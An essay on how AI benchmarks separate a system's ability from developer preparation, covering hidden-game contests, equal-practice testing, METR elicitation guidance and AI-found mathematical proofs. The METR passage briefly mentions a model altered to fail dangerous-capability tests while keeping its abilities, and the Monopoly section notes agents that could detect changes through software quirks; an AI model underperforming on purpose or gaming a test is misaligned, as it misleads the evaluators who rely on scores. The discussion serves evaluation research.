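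### General Video Game AI

The General Video Game AI competition, which began in 2014, also keeps the rules hidden. *General Video Game AI* (Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a reaction to contests built around a single game. In a car-racing contest that ran for more than five years, the entries got faster but also contained more and more engineering specific to that game. The organisers of the new competition decided to make such engineering impossible. Developers practise on public sets of ten games and can check their progress on a private set. The organisers base the final ranking on another private set, which they replace for every event.

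In the planning version of the contest, a program doesn't have access to the rules, but it can use the software to simulate the result of a move. It has 40 milliseconds to choose each move. YOLOBOT won four of the eight single-player planning contests between 2014 and 2018, and Return42 won another. Both programs check whether the game involves chance. In a game without chance, they search systematically for a good sequence of moves or a route to interesting objects. In a game with chance, YOLOBOT uses Monte Carlo tree search and Return42 uses random trial runs. The other three winners also searched through simulated moves.

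YOLOBOT's developers can't have solved the hidden games for it, but they had noticed that the competition contained two broad types of game that call for different methods, and they built that observation into YOLOBOT. The Duke researchers did much the same for ARC-AGI-3 when they gave a model a way to search its own history.

In a separate learning track, entries cannot use the simulator. The 2018 edition had three games, each with two practice levels and three secret levels. It received two entries, both from one group, and the winner outscored a random agent on only two of the nine secret levels. The organisers also ran a planning program that could use the simulator, and it outscored the winner on seven. This fits the complaint that much of a program's score comes from having a model of the game, although two entries are weak evidence of how well a learning program could have done.

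Keeping a level secret achieves little if developers already have one much like it. One of the organisers' sample agents, a standard deep-learning program, scored 61.5 on a secret level where even the planning program scored only 41.7. Perez-Liebana and colleagues explain that this level was very similar to a practice level. On the same game's other two secret levels, the agent scored −1 and 0.3.

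### Surprises in Monopoly

Developers entering these contests can at least design their programs knowing that every game will be new. SAIL-ON, a programme run by the US military research agency DARPA, instead changes a familiar game partway through. According to *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023), one set of groups creates the changes, called novelties, and another builds agents that have to detect them and adapt.

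*Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes the version that uses Monopoly. An agent might play 40 games in a row, the first nine with the usual rules. The game changes from the tenth one on, and the agent can't stop to retrain. There may be extra dice, or a tax square may cover five spaces. In one example, Boardwalk gets its own colour. A player normally has to own every property of a colour before building on any of them, so whoever buys Boardwalk can now build at once. An agent that understands what the colours are for should take advantage of this, but one that has only learned which properties are usually worth buying probably won't.

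The evaluators used about 45 to 50 novelties. They gave the other teams an example generator to practise with but kept the real one secret.

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports how one team's agent did in an independent evaluation, with 100 games per trial against three basic opponents. These are some of its win rates:

| Change to the game | This agent | Best competitor |
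|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 63.6% |
| New kinds of object, easy | 71.1% | 58.4% |
| New kinds of object, medium | 64.9% | 61.9% |
| New kinds of object, hard | 28.9% | 43.2% |
| Altered properties of objects, medium | 94.4% | 68.5% |
| Altered properties of objects, hard | 61.5% | 46.2% |
| Altered representation, hard | 81.6% | 67.7% |

The agent was clearly the better player of ordinary Monopoly, but with the hardest new objects the best competitor overtook it. The agent won only 29% of those games, not much more than the 25% that four equal players would each win on average. An evaluation with the usual rules would not have shown this.

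The other rows are harder to interpret. The agent won 94% of its games after medium changes to the properties of objects, far more than in normal Monopoly, so some of the changes may have made winning easier. After the hardest changes of representation it won 82%, but its score for detecting them was only 32%, so apparently it could often win without noticing that anything had changed. A hidden novelty tests adaptation only if ignoring it hurts performance, and evaluators could check this by giving the same novelty to an agent that can't adapt.

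### ARC-AGI-3's private games

ARC-AGI-3 combines hidden games with hidden rules. Only 25 of its 135 games are public, and the rest form two private sets of 55. ARC-AGI-2 published many more puzzles than it withheld. ARC Prize reversed the balance for ARC-AGI-3 because it wanted the public games to demonstrate the format, not to serve as training material. It also deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones.

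According to *ARC-AGI-3*, an in-house studio produced the games, and its designers had to avoid anything resembling an existing video game or another game in the set. Outsiders know each game only by a four-character code, because a title might give away the goal. Automated checks rejected levels that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 attempts.

The studio also had a practical test of whether two games were different enough. If a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solution programs combined, the games were probably too alike. This is similar to Chollet's use of program length to measure how much one solution contributes to another.

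The 50% threshold is more lenient than it sounds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shortest solution to each of two games is 1,000 characters long and that the two solutions share 800 of those characters. One program for both games needs the 800 shared characters plus 200 more for each game, or 1,200 in all. That is 40% shorter than the combined 2,000, so the games count as different. A program that solves both games can't be shorter than the shortest program for either one, so if the separate programs are already as short as possible, only games with essentially the same solution can fail the test. People seldom write programs that short, so more games may fail in practice, for example when one general method replaces two long lists of moves.

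Comparing games two at a time can also miss what a whole set has in common. If 55 games all shared the same 800 characters, a program for the full set would need about 11,800 characters instead of 55,000, or 79% fewer, even though every pair had passed the test. A developer could usefully write those 800 characters in advance. In addition to this test, ARC Prize's team reviewed every concept before anyone built the game.

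### How much to hold out

How much an evaluator should hide depends on what the score is supposed to show. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, in their 2024 paper *AI Agents That Matter*, distinguish four levels of generality that a benchmark for agents might aim at, and argue that a more general claim needs a more demanding hold-out. Applied to the number-series test, the levels look roughly like this:

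| Claim about the system | What to hold out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It handles one distribution of a task | New items from that distribution | More progressions of the usual size |
| It handles the task | Items from a different distribution | Progressions with much larger numbers |
| It handles a whole domain | Entire tasks | Kinds of series absent from the practice set |
| It is general | Entire domains | Problems that aren't number series |

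CoinRun's unseen levels support only the first kind of claim. General Game Playing and General Video Game AI hold out entire tasks within a domain, so they support the third, but only for games like those they use. The Monopoly novelties probably fall between the second and the third.

ARC-AGI-3 is harder to classify because how new it is depends on who takes the test. For a model whose developers had never thought about wordless grid games, the whole domain was new. ARC Prize wants its official leaderboard to capture this situation, which is why it offers the scores as a guide to how close AI is to human-level general intelligence. For a team that has spent months on the public games, the private ones are only new tasks in a familiar domain. The same 55 games therefore support a weaker claim about that team's system than about the first model, and any developer could have prepared on the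 public games since the launch.

### Does the problem just move up a level?

One objection to all these contests is that they only make developers prepare for something more general. If evaluators hide the items, developers prepare for the problem family, and if the family is hidden too, developers prepare for the format, and so on without end.

A 2025 preview of ARC-AGI-3 had three public and three hidden games. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes the program that took third place, which used no training and no language model. The program keeps a map of every screen it has seen and every action it has tried there, and goes to the nearest screen with something left to try. It ignores anything that looks like a status bar and clicks first on whatever looks most like a button. In later runs without a bug that had affected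 the official result, it completed a median of 16 levels of the hidden games. With a limit of 4,000 actions per game, an agent built on GPT-4.1 completed five, one fewer than random play.

Rudakov and colleagues hadn't seen the hidden games, but they knew from the public ones that the same action on the same screen always had the same result. Their method depends on this, and they say it would fail in a game with chance or hidden information. They had worked out this feature of the format themselves and left the program to explore the hidden games. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the two entries ahead of theirs also tried as many actions as possible to find a winning combination by chance.

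The preview ranked entries by levels completed and allowed up to 96,000 actions in a game, which rewarded patient exploration. The final benchmark scores efficiency, which removes most of the reward for trying everything, but developers can still look for other regularities.

Whoever makes the tasks may also limit how new they can be. Pell's grammar cannot express castling. General Video Game AI uses a description language for two-dimensional arcade games, and every ARC-AGI-3 game has the same grid and the same few controls. Pell admitted that a "naive but fast program" might beat more sophisticated ones because his class of games was restricted.

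The usual reply is that preparing for a wide enough range of tasks amounts to building an ability. An engineer who expects five kinds of series can write a rule for each, but if the test might contain any of several thousand kinds, that becomes impractical, and it is better to build a program that finds the rules itself. The engineer has still prepared for the test, but the program has to find the solutions, as Chollet's argument requires. Block made the same allowance for machines whose makers give them general ways of learning.

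The reply seems right, provided that the range is wide. Monte Carlo tree search did well in both General Game Playing and General Video Game AI, which had different games, rule languages and time limits, so it can't be just a trick for one format. Speed alone doesn't explain its success either. Perez-Liebana and colleagues cite an experiment that gave the method up to 30 times as much computing as usual on their video games, and its results improved only marginally. But in both contests the programs could look ahead by simulating moves, and Monte Carlo tree search isn't much use without that. Developers who prepared for these games built a real ability, but it extended only to games that programs could simulate. Genesereth and Björnsson conceded in 2013 that the technology had not yet found widespread use outside general game playing.

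Anyone who wants to know whether a developer has built an ability or exploited a format should therefore test the finished system in a different format, because counting the hidden tasks isn't enough. If a system built for ARC-AGI-3 could also handle the Monopoly novelties without its developers changing it, that would be better evidence of ability than its score on another 55 grid games.

A hidden task only has to be one the developer didn't anticipate. It doesn't have to be original. The Fibonacci sequence is centuries old, and the engineer's program still fails on it. But a developer who can generate millions of practice tasks is harder to surprise, so it helps to have designers who work independently of one another. A team that has studied one designer's games will find another's harder to predict.

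### Leaks and costs

Hidden tasks tend to become less hidden with use. ARC Prize accepts a small risk that its semi-private games will leak, because testing a commercial model means sending the games to the company's computers. It gives very few partners access to the fully private ones. General Video Game AI lets developers see how they rank on the private validation games before the deadline, which can guide their design even though they don't learn the games' names. SAIL-ON's evaluators periodically release some of the novelties they have used, to help teams do better in the next round. This is useful for research, but developers also learn from it what sort of surprise to expect.

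Kejriwal and Thomas say their evaluation also depends on the teams' good faith. An agent could detect a novelty from an incidental quirk in the software instead of from how the game is going, and the teams have to refrain from building such agents.

Replacing used tasks is expensive because people still have to invent most of them. In 2017, General Video Game AI invited entries for programs that generate game rules and received none. ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on 486 people, who made 2,893 attempts, and kept 135 of the games. Each participant was paid $115 to $140 per session, for a total of $56,000 to $68,000 if everyone came only once. That excludes a $5 bonus for each game solved and the much larger job of designing the games. Running one leading model on the full set can cost tens of thousands of dollars more.

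Replacing tasks also makes scores harder to compare. If a program wins more games this year than last year's winner did, it may be better, or the new games may be easier. Evaluators can check by running last year's winner on the new games, if it still works.

Finally, outsiders can't examine hidden tasks for mistakes that anyone could point out in a public benchmark, such as an ambiguous question or a game that is easier than its designers thought, so they have to trust the evaluator. For instance, nobody outside ARC Prize can play both the public and the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games to find out which are easier.

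## Freezing, equalising and reporting preparation

Hidden tasks are expensive to make and tend to leak. Evaluators can also keep the tasks unchanged and control preparation, for example by making developers stop work before the test or by giving every system the same practice.

### Stopping work before the test

Data scientists normally adapt a learning program to each new data set by hand. They choose a method, adjust its settings, look at the results and try again. The ChaLearn AutoML challenge, which ran from December 2014 to May 2016, asked for programs that could do this themselves. *Analysis of the AutoML Challenge Series 2015–2018* (Guyon, Sun-Hosoya and colleagues, 2019) describes how teams submitted code, which the organisers ran on five new data sets, usually with 20 minutes for each. The data came as tables of numbers with no description of what they were about, and nobody could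 step in if a program went wrong.

In most rounds, the organisers then released the same data sets. Teams could tune their systems by hand for more than a month before a final test, so the contest provides a comparison that most benchmarks lack. The overall winner, AAD Freiburg, got these scores, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Round | Blind test | After manual tuning |
|---|---|---|
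| 1 | 0.640 | 0.748 |
| 2 | 0.353 | 0.498 |
| 3 | No working solution | 0.807 |
| 4 | 0.388 | 0.524 |

Guyon, Chaabane and colleagues (2016), in *A brief Review of the ChaLearn AutoML Challenge*, report that the leading teams improved by 15% to 35%, excluding round 3. This is probably an upper limit on the gain from tuning, because teams could also use their own computers in the second phase, without a time limit.

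A side contest suggests that choosing settings by hand was worth less than that. Participants tried to beat auto-sklearn, AAD Freiburg's program, on one of the data sets by picking the settings themselves. Nobody succeeded, including its designers. This evidence is limited, however, because participants had to use the same toolkit as the program and the contest covered only one data set.

Round 3 introduced large tables of mostly zeros. Every program but one failed the blind test, largely because of limits on memory and time, and the exception scored only 0.09. Once the teams had fixed their code, the round wasn't particularly hard. People mostly repaired programs here rather than working out what the data meant, but a before-and-after comparison counts both as human help.

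Hiding the subject of the data kept some human knowledge out. Most of the 28 teams that answered a survey had not designed new columns from the existing ones, a common way to use expertise about a field. Guyon and colleagues think this was largely because the teams didn't know which field the data came from. But teams could still prepare for tabular data in general. One successful entry, AutoCompete, used knowledge of similar data sets to decide which settings to try.

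Developers can also prepare for data unlike the data they are tested on. For a second contest in 2018, the organisers deliberately chose some practice data sets that weren't necessarily like the final ones. AAD Freiburg had an average rank of 9.0 on the practice data but won the blind test with an average rank of 2.8.

Freezing a system only prevents developers from helping it afterwards. The engineer's two-rule program would pass a blind test on new progressions, because the engineer did the useful work before the freeze. Freezing therefore has to be combined with tasks that developers couldn't anticipate.

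### Separate tracks for human help

Some programs are meant to receive human advice about each kind of problem, and a contest can put them in a separate category, as the International Planning Competition did in 2002. A planning program gets a description of a situation, the available actions and a goal, and looks for a sequence of actions that achieves the goal. In one type of problem, trucks have to make deliveries but can't move without a driver.

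Long and Fox (2011), in *The 3rd International Planning Competition*, report the results of the contest, which they organised. Fully automatic planners worked from the description alone. For the "hand-coded" planners, developers could study each type of problem and write rules to guide the search. A rule for deliveries might be never to unload a package that is already on its way to the right place. These are the results for the three hand-coded planners and the three automatic ones that solved the most problems:

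| Planner | Type | Solved | Attempted | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLPlan | Hand-coded | 894 | 894 | 100% |
| TALPlanner | Hand-coded | 610 | 610 | 100% |
| SHOP2 | Hand-coded | 899 | 904 | 99% |
| LPG | Automatic | 372 | 428 | 87% |
| FF | Automatic | 237 | 284 | 83% |
| MIPS | Automatic | 331 | 508 | 65% |

The hand-coded planners therefore led the best automatic one by 12 or 13 percentage points. But they also had large problems to solve, which Long and Fox considered beyond the automatic planners. (FF tried 76 of these and solved 70, so that judgement was too pessimistic.)

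A fairer comparison uses the 102 smaller problems that both groups faced, each in four versions. The number of problems solved by both LPG and a hand-coded rival was 99 in the basic version, 100 when actions took a fixed time, 93 when the time varied with the circumstances, and 83 when the problem involved quantities such as fuel. The hand-coded planners solved nearly all the problems, so human knowledge of the domain added about 2 to 19 percentage points to the share solved, depending on the version.

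It seems to have made more difference to speed. On basic problems that both could solve, TLPlan was about 2.6 times as fast as FF by Long and Fox's measure. TLPlan was nearly twenty times as fast as LPG on problems with timed actions, but that figure overstates the benefit, because the organisers used LPG results from a setting that aimed for good plans instead of quick ones.

The hand-coded planners didn't consistently produce better plans, although one set of satellite problems shows how much a person's understanding could add. The stated goals were almost trivial, such as pointing each satellite at a given target by the end, but the score depended on how much data the satellites collected. FF found short plans that met the goals and collected no data. TLPlan and SHOP2 collected far more than either automatic planner that attempted these problems, presumably because their developers had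 understood how the plans were scored.

Long and Fox wanted to measure how much work the rules took, but found no useful way to do it. One competitor said that the results would have been significantly worse with less time to prepare. Long and Fox also couldn't separate a planner's own contribution from that of its rules. Running TLPlan without its rules would have helped separate the two, because TLPlan and FF are different programs and the rules may not explain the whole gap between them. ARC Prize's results with the Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses come closer to such a test, because both use the same model.

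### The same practice for every model

Sorting language models into similar tracks would be hard, because developers seldom disclose their training data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest giving every model the same practice before the test. They compare the problem to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

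The researchers trained every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before testing it on MMLU, and on about 600,000 math problems before testing it on GSM8K. This should even out the models' preparation if practice has diminishing returns. Suppose one model has already seen 10,000 similar questions and another has seen none. After both practise on 100,000 more, the totals are 110,000 and 100,000, and the head start should hardly matter.

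This practice nearly eliminated the newer models' lead on both benchmarks. To check that the method removes the effect of earlier practice, the researchers first gave some of the older models practice on the task, which put them about 9 points ahead of the unpractised versions on MMLU and 22 points ahead on GSM8K. They then trained both groups on the same material, and the gap fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

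The correction also reduces the apparent progress. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how far the best scores at each level of training compute had risen since November 2023. After equal practice, the improvement was about a sixth as large on MMLU and a fifth as large on GSM8K. But newer models could still be more useful. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which took similar compute to train but is far larger and so costs more to run.

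Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, using each benchmark's own training questions. They tested whether the benchmarks would then rank the models more consistently. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of models that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks agreed on about 88% of pairs on average, up from 76%.

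The extra training might have produced this agreement by making the models more alike. Zhang and colleagues have some evidence against that. Among models without instruction training, those that predicted ordinary text better before the extra training tended to rank higher on the benchmarks after it, with an average τ of 0.78. However, the researchers left out six benchmarks where the training had odd results, such as failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. Including them might weaken the agreement. The researchers also tested no model with more than 14 billion parameters.

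It is also difficult to decide what the models should practise on. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained the same small model on 1,000 examples from each of four data sets. Its accuracy on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark varied by over 16% with the choice of data. An evaluator could change the ranking of models by choosing different practice material.

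Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer. The model first trains on that question with reinforcement learning, then practises on the benchmark's own questions without seeing the answers. It attempts each question several times, and the procedure rewards whichever answer it gives most often.

Wang and Heckel applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, and to versions of it that other researchers had trained further to reason better. In the published results, those versions led the original by an average of 27 points. After the practice, the lead almost disappeared, though versions trained on the output of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, kept some of it.

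Although the models practised on test questions, they did about as well on the half that the researchers had kept out of the practice. The procedure supplied only one correct answer, so nearly all of the original model's improvement must have come from knowledge it already had. This supports Wang and Heckel's conclusion that many reported gains in reasoning were largely gains in familiarity with the task, at least for the models they tested.

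Testing models after equal practice measures what they can achieve with preparation, which Zhang and colleagues call their potential. They recommend this measure to anyone choosing a model to adapt for a particular job, but accept that ordinary testing still better shows how a model performs as delivered. Some companies make it hard for outsiders to train their models, which limits the method's use.

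A test given after equal practice doesn't measure how a system copes with a task it is seeing for the first time. If every system practises on Fibonacci series before being tested on them, the test may show which one learned them best, but not which would have worked out the rule without practice.

### When evaluators want strong preparation

Someone who tests a model for dangerous capabilities has the opposite worry, that a low score may only mean nobody tried hard enough to get the model to succeed, and that a criminal might try harder. Evaluators therefore practise "elicitation", which means working to bring out what a model can do.

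Guidelines from METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for such capabilities, recommend at least basic training in following instructions and using tools, along with the best available harness. One reason is that a thief could train a stolen model further, and users of a public model will try many approaches. Another is that a developer might have altered a model so that it fails the particular tests while keeping most of its abilities.

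Evaluators first work on a set of practice tasks and then run a separate test set. METR tells them to treat failures differently according to the cause:

- "Spurious" failures are easy to fix and don't reflect the model's ability. Examples are a bug that cuts off the instructions and a refusal on ethical grounds. Evaluators should correct these even during the final test, or count the run as a success.
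- "Real" failures have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept. Evaluators should try to reduce them on the practice tasks, but leave any that occur in the final test.
- "Tradeoffs" are failures that have an easy fix for one task, but the fix may cause trouble elsewhere. A model may check its work so carefully that it runs out of budget, for example. Evaluators can correct these during the final test or try to solve them beforehand.

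The programs that ran out of memory in round 3 of the AutoML challenge probably failed spuriously in this sense. METR lets evaluators give a model generally useful facts, such as how its tools work, but counts a failure for lack of a task-specific hint as real. So if a model failed a number series in the final test, an evaluator could not respond by telling it to check the differences. Even when evaluators aim to help the model as much as possible, METR doesn't want them to solve the task for it.

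The guidelines also include checks on the evaluators. If the score is much higher on the practice tasks than on the test set, the preparation may fit the practice tasks too closely. Evaluators should declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and ideally another team should then try to find one.

Strong elicitation can also mislead evaluators. METR's *autonomy evals guide* warns that they will overestimate a model if they mistake real failures for spurious ones. METR calls its recommendations "reasoned guesses", and it had not used them in a full evaluation when it published them.

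When judging danger, it doesn't matter much who gets credit for a high score. If a model can do something harmful with an expert's harness, other people may be able to build a similar one. But the same score would be poor evidence of what the model could do by itself on an unfamiliar task. A low score is reassuring only if the evaluators made a serious effort to raise it.

### What a score report should state

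Readers need to know whether a score of 80% came from a frozen program on unfamiliar data or from a model that experts had spent weeks preparing. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), which describes tests for AI agents based on animal experiments, notes that comparative psychologists interpret an animal's result in light of its previous training and its familiarity with the set-up. The paper's test tasks are separate from training, so each developer designs a training curriculum. Comparing scores therefore means comparing each learning algorithm together with its curriculum.

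Some developers already report part of this history. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings. This is a good check for copied or reworded test items, but tasks that pass it could still give a model a lot of practice at the kind of work in the test.

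A fuller report would cover the points below. The right-hand column fills them in for the engineer's number-series program, with some invented details.

| What to state | Number-series program |
|---|---|
| What the developers knew about the tasks, and when | The engineer read every item before writing the code |
| When they stopped work, and how often they had tested the system by then | After one trial run on the full test |
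| How much the system practised on this kind of task, and on what material | No training |
| What the harness or built-in rules contain, and who wrote them | Rules for constant differences and constant ratios, written by the engineer |
| How much human work and computing the preparation took | One hour on a laptop |
| The score without that preparation, or after equal practice | 0% without the two rules |
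| What the score is supposed to measure | Skill at continuing progressions |

The score without the preparation is the most useful entry because it measures the developer's contribution, which the other entries only describe. It is also the hardest to supply for a large language model, since leaving material out of pretraining means training the model again. Removing a specialised harness is much easier, and evaluators can do it without the developer's help.

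If evaluators don't know what a model trained on, they should write "unknown" in that row. Readers would then know not to treat the score as a measure of how the model handles a task it has never seen, even if the evaluators had never shown it the task themselves.

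## Cases where no human supplied the solution

When a score report lists a model's practice as "unknown", readers usually can't tell whether the developers supplied the solution. They can tell if the problem was unsolved, because no developer had a solution to supply. The first step of Chollet's argument therefore fails in such cases.

The argument also assumes the developer is a person. AI systems now write much of the code and practice material that people used to write, so a system's solution may come from another AI system or from an earlier version of itself.

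### A test made of unsolved problems

Epoch AI, a research group, runs FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. It expanded the benchmark to 50 problems in July 2026. Working mathematicians propose the problems. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, an editorial board of three mathematicians then judges how much a solution would matter. Even in the lowest of the four tiers, a problem must be at least ten years old and at least two independent teams must have worked on it.

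An unsolved problem has no answer key, so Epoch AI accepts only problems for which a program, called a verifier, can check a proposed solution. One of the original problems asked for a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a particular set of symmetries, the Mathieu group M₂₃. A computer can quickly check whether a given polynomial qualifies, but when Epoch AI chose the problem, no known technique, including large-scale search, could find one.

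Each model gets four attempts at a problem, with programming tools, web search and up to a million tokens (word fragments) of output per attempt. Web search would invalidate most benchmarks, but these problems have no published solutions to look up. Epoch AI retires a problem once someone publishes a solution, so it doesn't give models a percentage score and reports only which problems have been solved and how significant they were.

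Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the post that announced the pilot version, reports that GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve "warm-up" variants with known solutions but showed little promise on the open problems themselves. Sometimes they recognised a problem as open and gave up. This comparison is close to a test of how the score changes when the human solution is removed, although the open problems were presumably harder anyway. Both models are now about a year old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

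A success on this benchmark is much better evidence about a model's ability than a failure. Epoch AI estimates that at least 10% of the problems, and probably less than 40%, have no solution that a verifier could accept, so failing on one of those does not show a lack of skill. Because a verifier must check each solution, the benchmark also favours problems that ask for a concrete object or an algorithm, and Epoch AI acknowledges that AI may be unusually good at those.

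### What developers can still contribute

If the number-series test ended with a series whose rule nobody had found, the engineer couldn't write that rule into the program. But the engineer could make the program search combinations of known operations, as Wind's program did for the ARC puzzles. Any solution would then come from the program, though the engineer would still have supplied the method and chosen the operations.

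Epoch AI published a list of such complications before any of its problems had been solved, so that nobody could accuse it of changing its standards later. One is prior art. If an existing paper had already done most of the work, and the mathematicians who tried the problem hadn't come across it, a model trained on nearly everything would have a large advantage without needing many new ideas. Epoch AI would discount that kind of success, but it wouldn't discount a solution that adapted known results in new ways, because much of mathematics works that way. In July 2026, Epoch AI wrote that even the most impressive AI results so far had applied known techniques.

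Computing power is another complication. A company might solve a problem by running a month-long supercomputer search that no mathematician could have paid for, and the solution would then require less insight than the problem's history suggests.

People also choose the problems. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, said on the group's podcast that the hardest part of building the benchmark was thinking of suitable problems, and that AI systems weren't very good at it.

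A developer can also supply a checker. Epoch AI sells access to its verifiers, and OpenAI was the only buyer at the July launch. A buyer can run a model on a problem repeatedly without asking a mathematician to read each attempt. This is valuable, but it reveals very little about the solution. If the first 999,999 attempts fail and the next one passes, the verifier's results show only that attempt 1,000,000 was the first to pass, and that number takes about 20 bits to write down.

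In Chollet's formulas, H(Sol), the length of the shortest solution, is small even for a problem that nobody can solve. A short program could list every polynomial of degree 23 with whole-number coefficients, run the verifier on each, and stop at the first that passes. It would eventually find the answer, but the search would take too long to be practical, and algorithmic complexity ignores running time. Mathematicians lacked a way to reach the answer in a reasonable time, so a measure of credit for open problems would have to take running time into account.

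### The 3-SAT algorithm

In the 3-SAT problem, you get a list of conditions, each involving three on-off switches, and have to determine whether some setting of the switches meets them all. With n switches there are 2ⁿ settings, or about a billion for 30 switches, and each extra switch doubles the number. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that for any algorithm, the time needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of switches. This is called the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

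An internal Claude model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) on October 16, 2026, with a faster algorithm for 3-SAT whose proof has passed a computer check. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the model found the core algorithm with 14 million tokens of output and "no human input". Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (Novaknown, 2026) says that AI models also wrote the version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and that other instances of the same models reviewed it.

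A person is unlikely to have supplied the solution. By Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers assume the hypothesis or a stronger version of it, so a developer who had built in the expert view would have told the model that no such algorithm exists. People were also slow to understand the result. The paper's entry in an online repository lists the extent of human understanding as "some parts". OpenAI's model found an algorithm with the same running time on the same day, and Novaknown cites a report in *Science* that the first version was "completely unreadable" and that a team spent ten days rewriting it.

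"No human input" describes the search for the algorithm, not what came before it. Anthropic trained the model, and presumably somebody there gave it the problem. The finished paper cites 92 earlier works, on subjects ranging from the structure of satisfiability problems to the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. The dates may coincide because recent research had brought the answer within reach, or because two companies' models had become good enough at about the same time. Either way, every computer scientist also had access to the earlier papers.

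In another case, a person played only a small part. Anthropic describes how Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a famous question about where a certain function equals zero. The model tried 650 ideas without success. After Sumner told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself and found a new lower bound related to the hypothesis. Sumner chose the problem but not the mathematical approach. Telling the model to try again probably mattered, since it had stopped.

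### The Cohen–Lenstra case

Every whole number can be broken into primes in only one way. This fails in some larger number systems called quadratic fields, and an object called the class group measures how badly it fails. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted the statistics of these groups. For example, they predicted that the class group of an imaginary quadratic field has, on average, exactly 2 elements for which five copies of the element add up to zero.

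Mathematicians had proved the corresponding result for three in 1971, but for five they couldn't even show that the average stayed below some fixed limit. Google DeepMind's agents proved the prediction for five in a paper released in December 2026, and the main theorem passed a computer check in Lean. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that the agents were part of Cogentic, a system running on an internal version of Gemini 4, and that the discovery and later advances came from the system under the guidance of Carlo Pagano, a number theorist at DeepMind and Concordia University. Pagano was well qualified to guide it, having been Lenstra's doctoral student, according to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (2026).

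The fullest account of who did what comes from a Chinese technology outlet, in 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026). It describes this sequence:

1. Cogentic greatly improved a limit on the average that had stood for 26 years.
2. It proved that the average stays below a fixed limit.
3. The research team urged it to go for the exact value. It proved first that the average is greater than 1, and then that it is 2.
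4. Only then did Pagano understand enough of the proof to identify its central idea.
5. He generalised the idea to other primes and gave it back to the agents, who used it to prove further results.

Cogentic's central idea was to introduce a second element, y, and replace the equation 5x = 0 (five copies of x add up to zero) with two shorter ones, 2x = y and 2y = −x. Substituting the first into the second gives 4x = −x, which is 5x = 0 again. Each new equation involves only three terms, such as x, x and y, so the agents could use geometric tools that mathematicians had developed for the three-term case. The rest of the proof was much harder and drew on a distant branch of mathematics. The proof fits Epoch AI's description of AI results as known techniques, but nobody had combined these techniques before.

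On this account, the agents deserve most of the credit for the proof. Telling them to aim for the exact value gave them a goal, but that goal had been in print since 1984. The later results are more of a joint effort, because Pagano supplied the general method behind them. This assessment would change if his guidance for the proof had included pairing each element with its double, the idea that made the problem manageable. The text of his instructions to Cogentic would be the best evidence of what he contributed, just as the engineer's code is for the number-series program.

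Cogentic's developers gave the harness a good deal of advice about how to do research but nothing about class groups. The system divides a problem into several lines of attack, which separate agents pursue in parallel. Some reviewers then look for errors in each draft, while others compare the drafts for shared mistakes. The reviewers assume that every step is wrong until someone has proved it. If a draft fails, the system keeps any part that holds up and records the dead ends. The coordinating agents aren't allowed to hold mathematical opinions or favour one approach.

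Cogentic has also produced new results without the help of a mathematician such as Pagano. 杨 (2026), in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论*, reports six papers that the system produced in November from the original problem statements alone. One improved a limit, unchanged since 1992, on the time needed to factor large numbers. Because these papers concern different problems, they can't show how much Pagano added to the work on the 1984 prediction. Google DeepMind could find out by giving Cogentic that prediction again without him, using a model that hadn't been exposed to the proof.

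### Dividing the credit

Epoch AI has had to decide such cases for its benchmark and has changed its rules in the process. When a team found the M₂₃ polynomial in August 2026 with help from AI, Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by humans. To count a problem as solved by AI, it required the core ideas to come unambiguously from AI, and one member of the team had said it would probably be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line". A day later, Epoch AI provisionally marked another problem as solved by AI, although the announcement credited three people as well as Claude.

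In September Epoch AI introduced a third label, "human + AI", for problems where AI was instrumental but didn't work autonomously. It suggests that people who need a two-way split count these as AI solutions, whereas the old rule counted them as human. The number of problems AI has "solved" can therefore rise without any change in what AI did.

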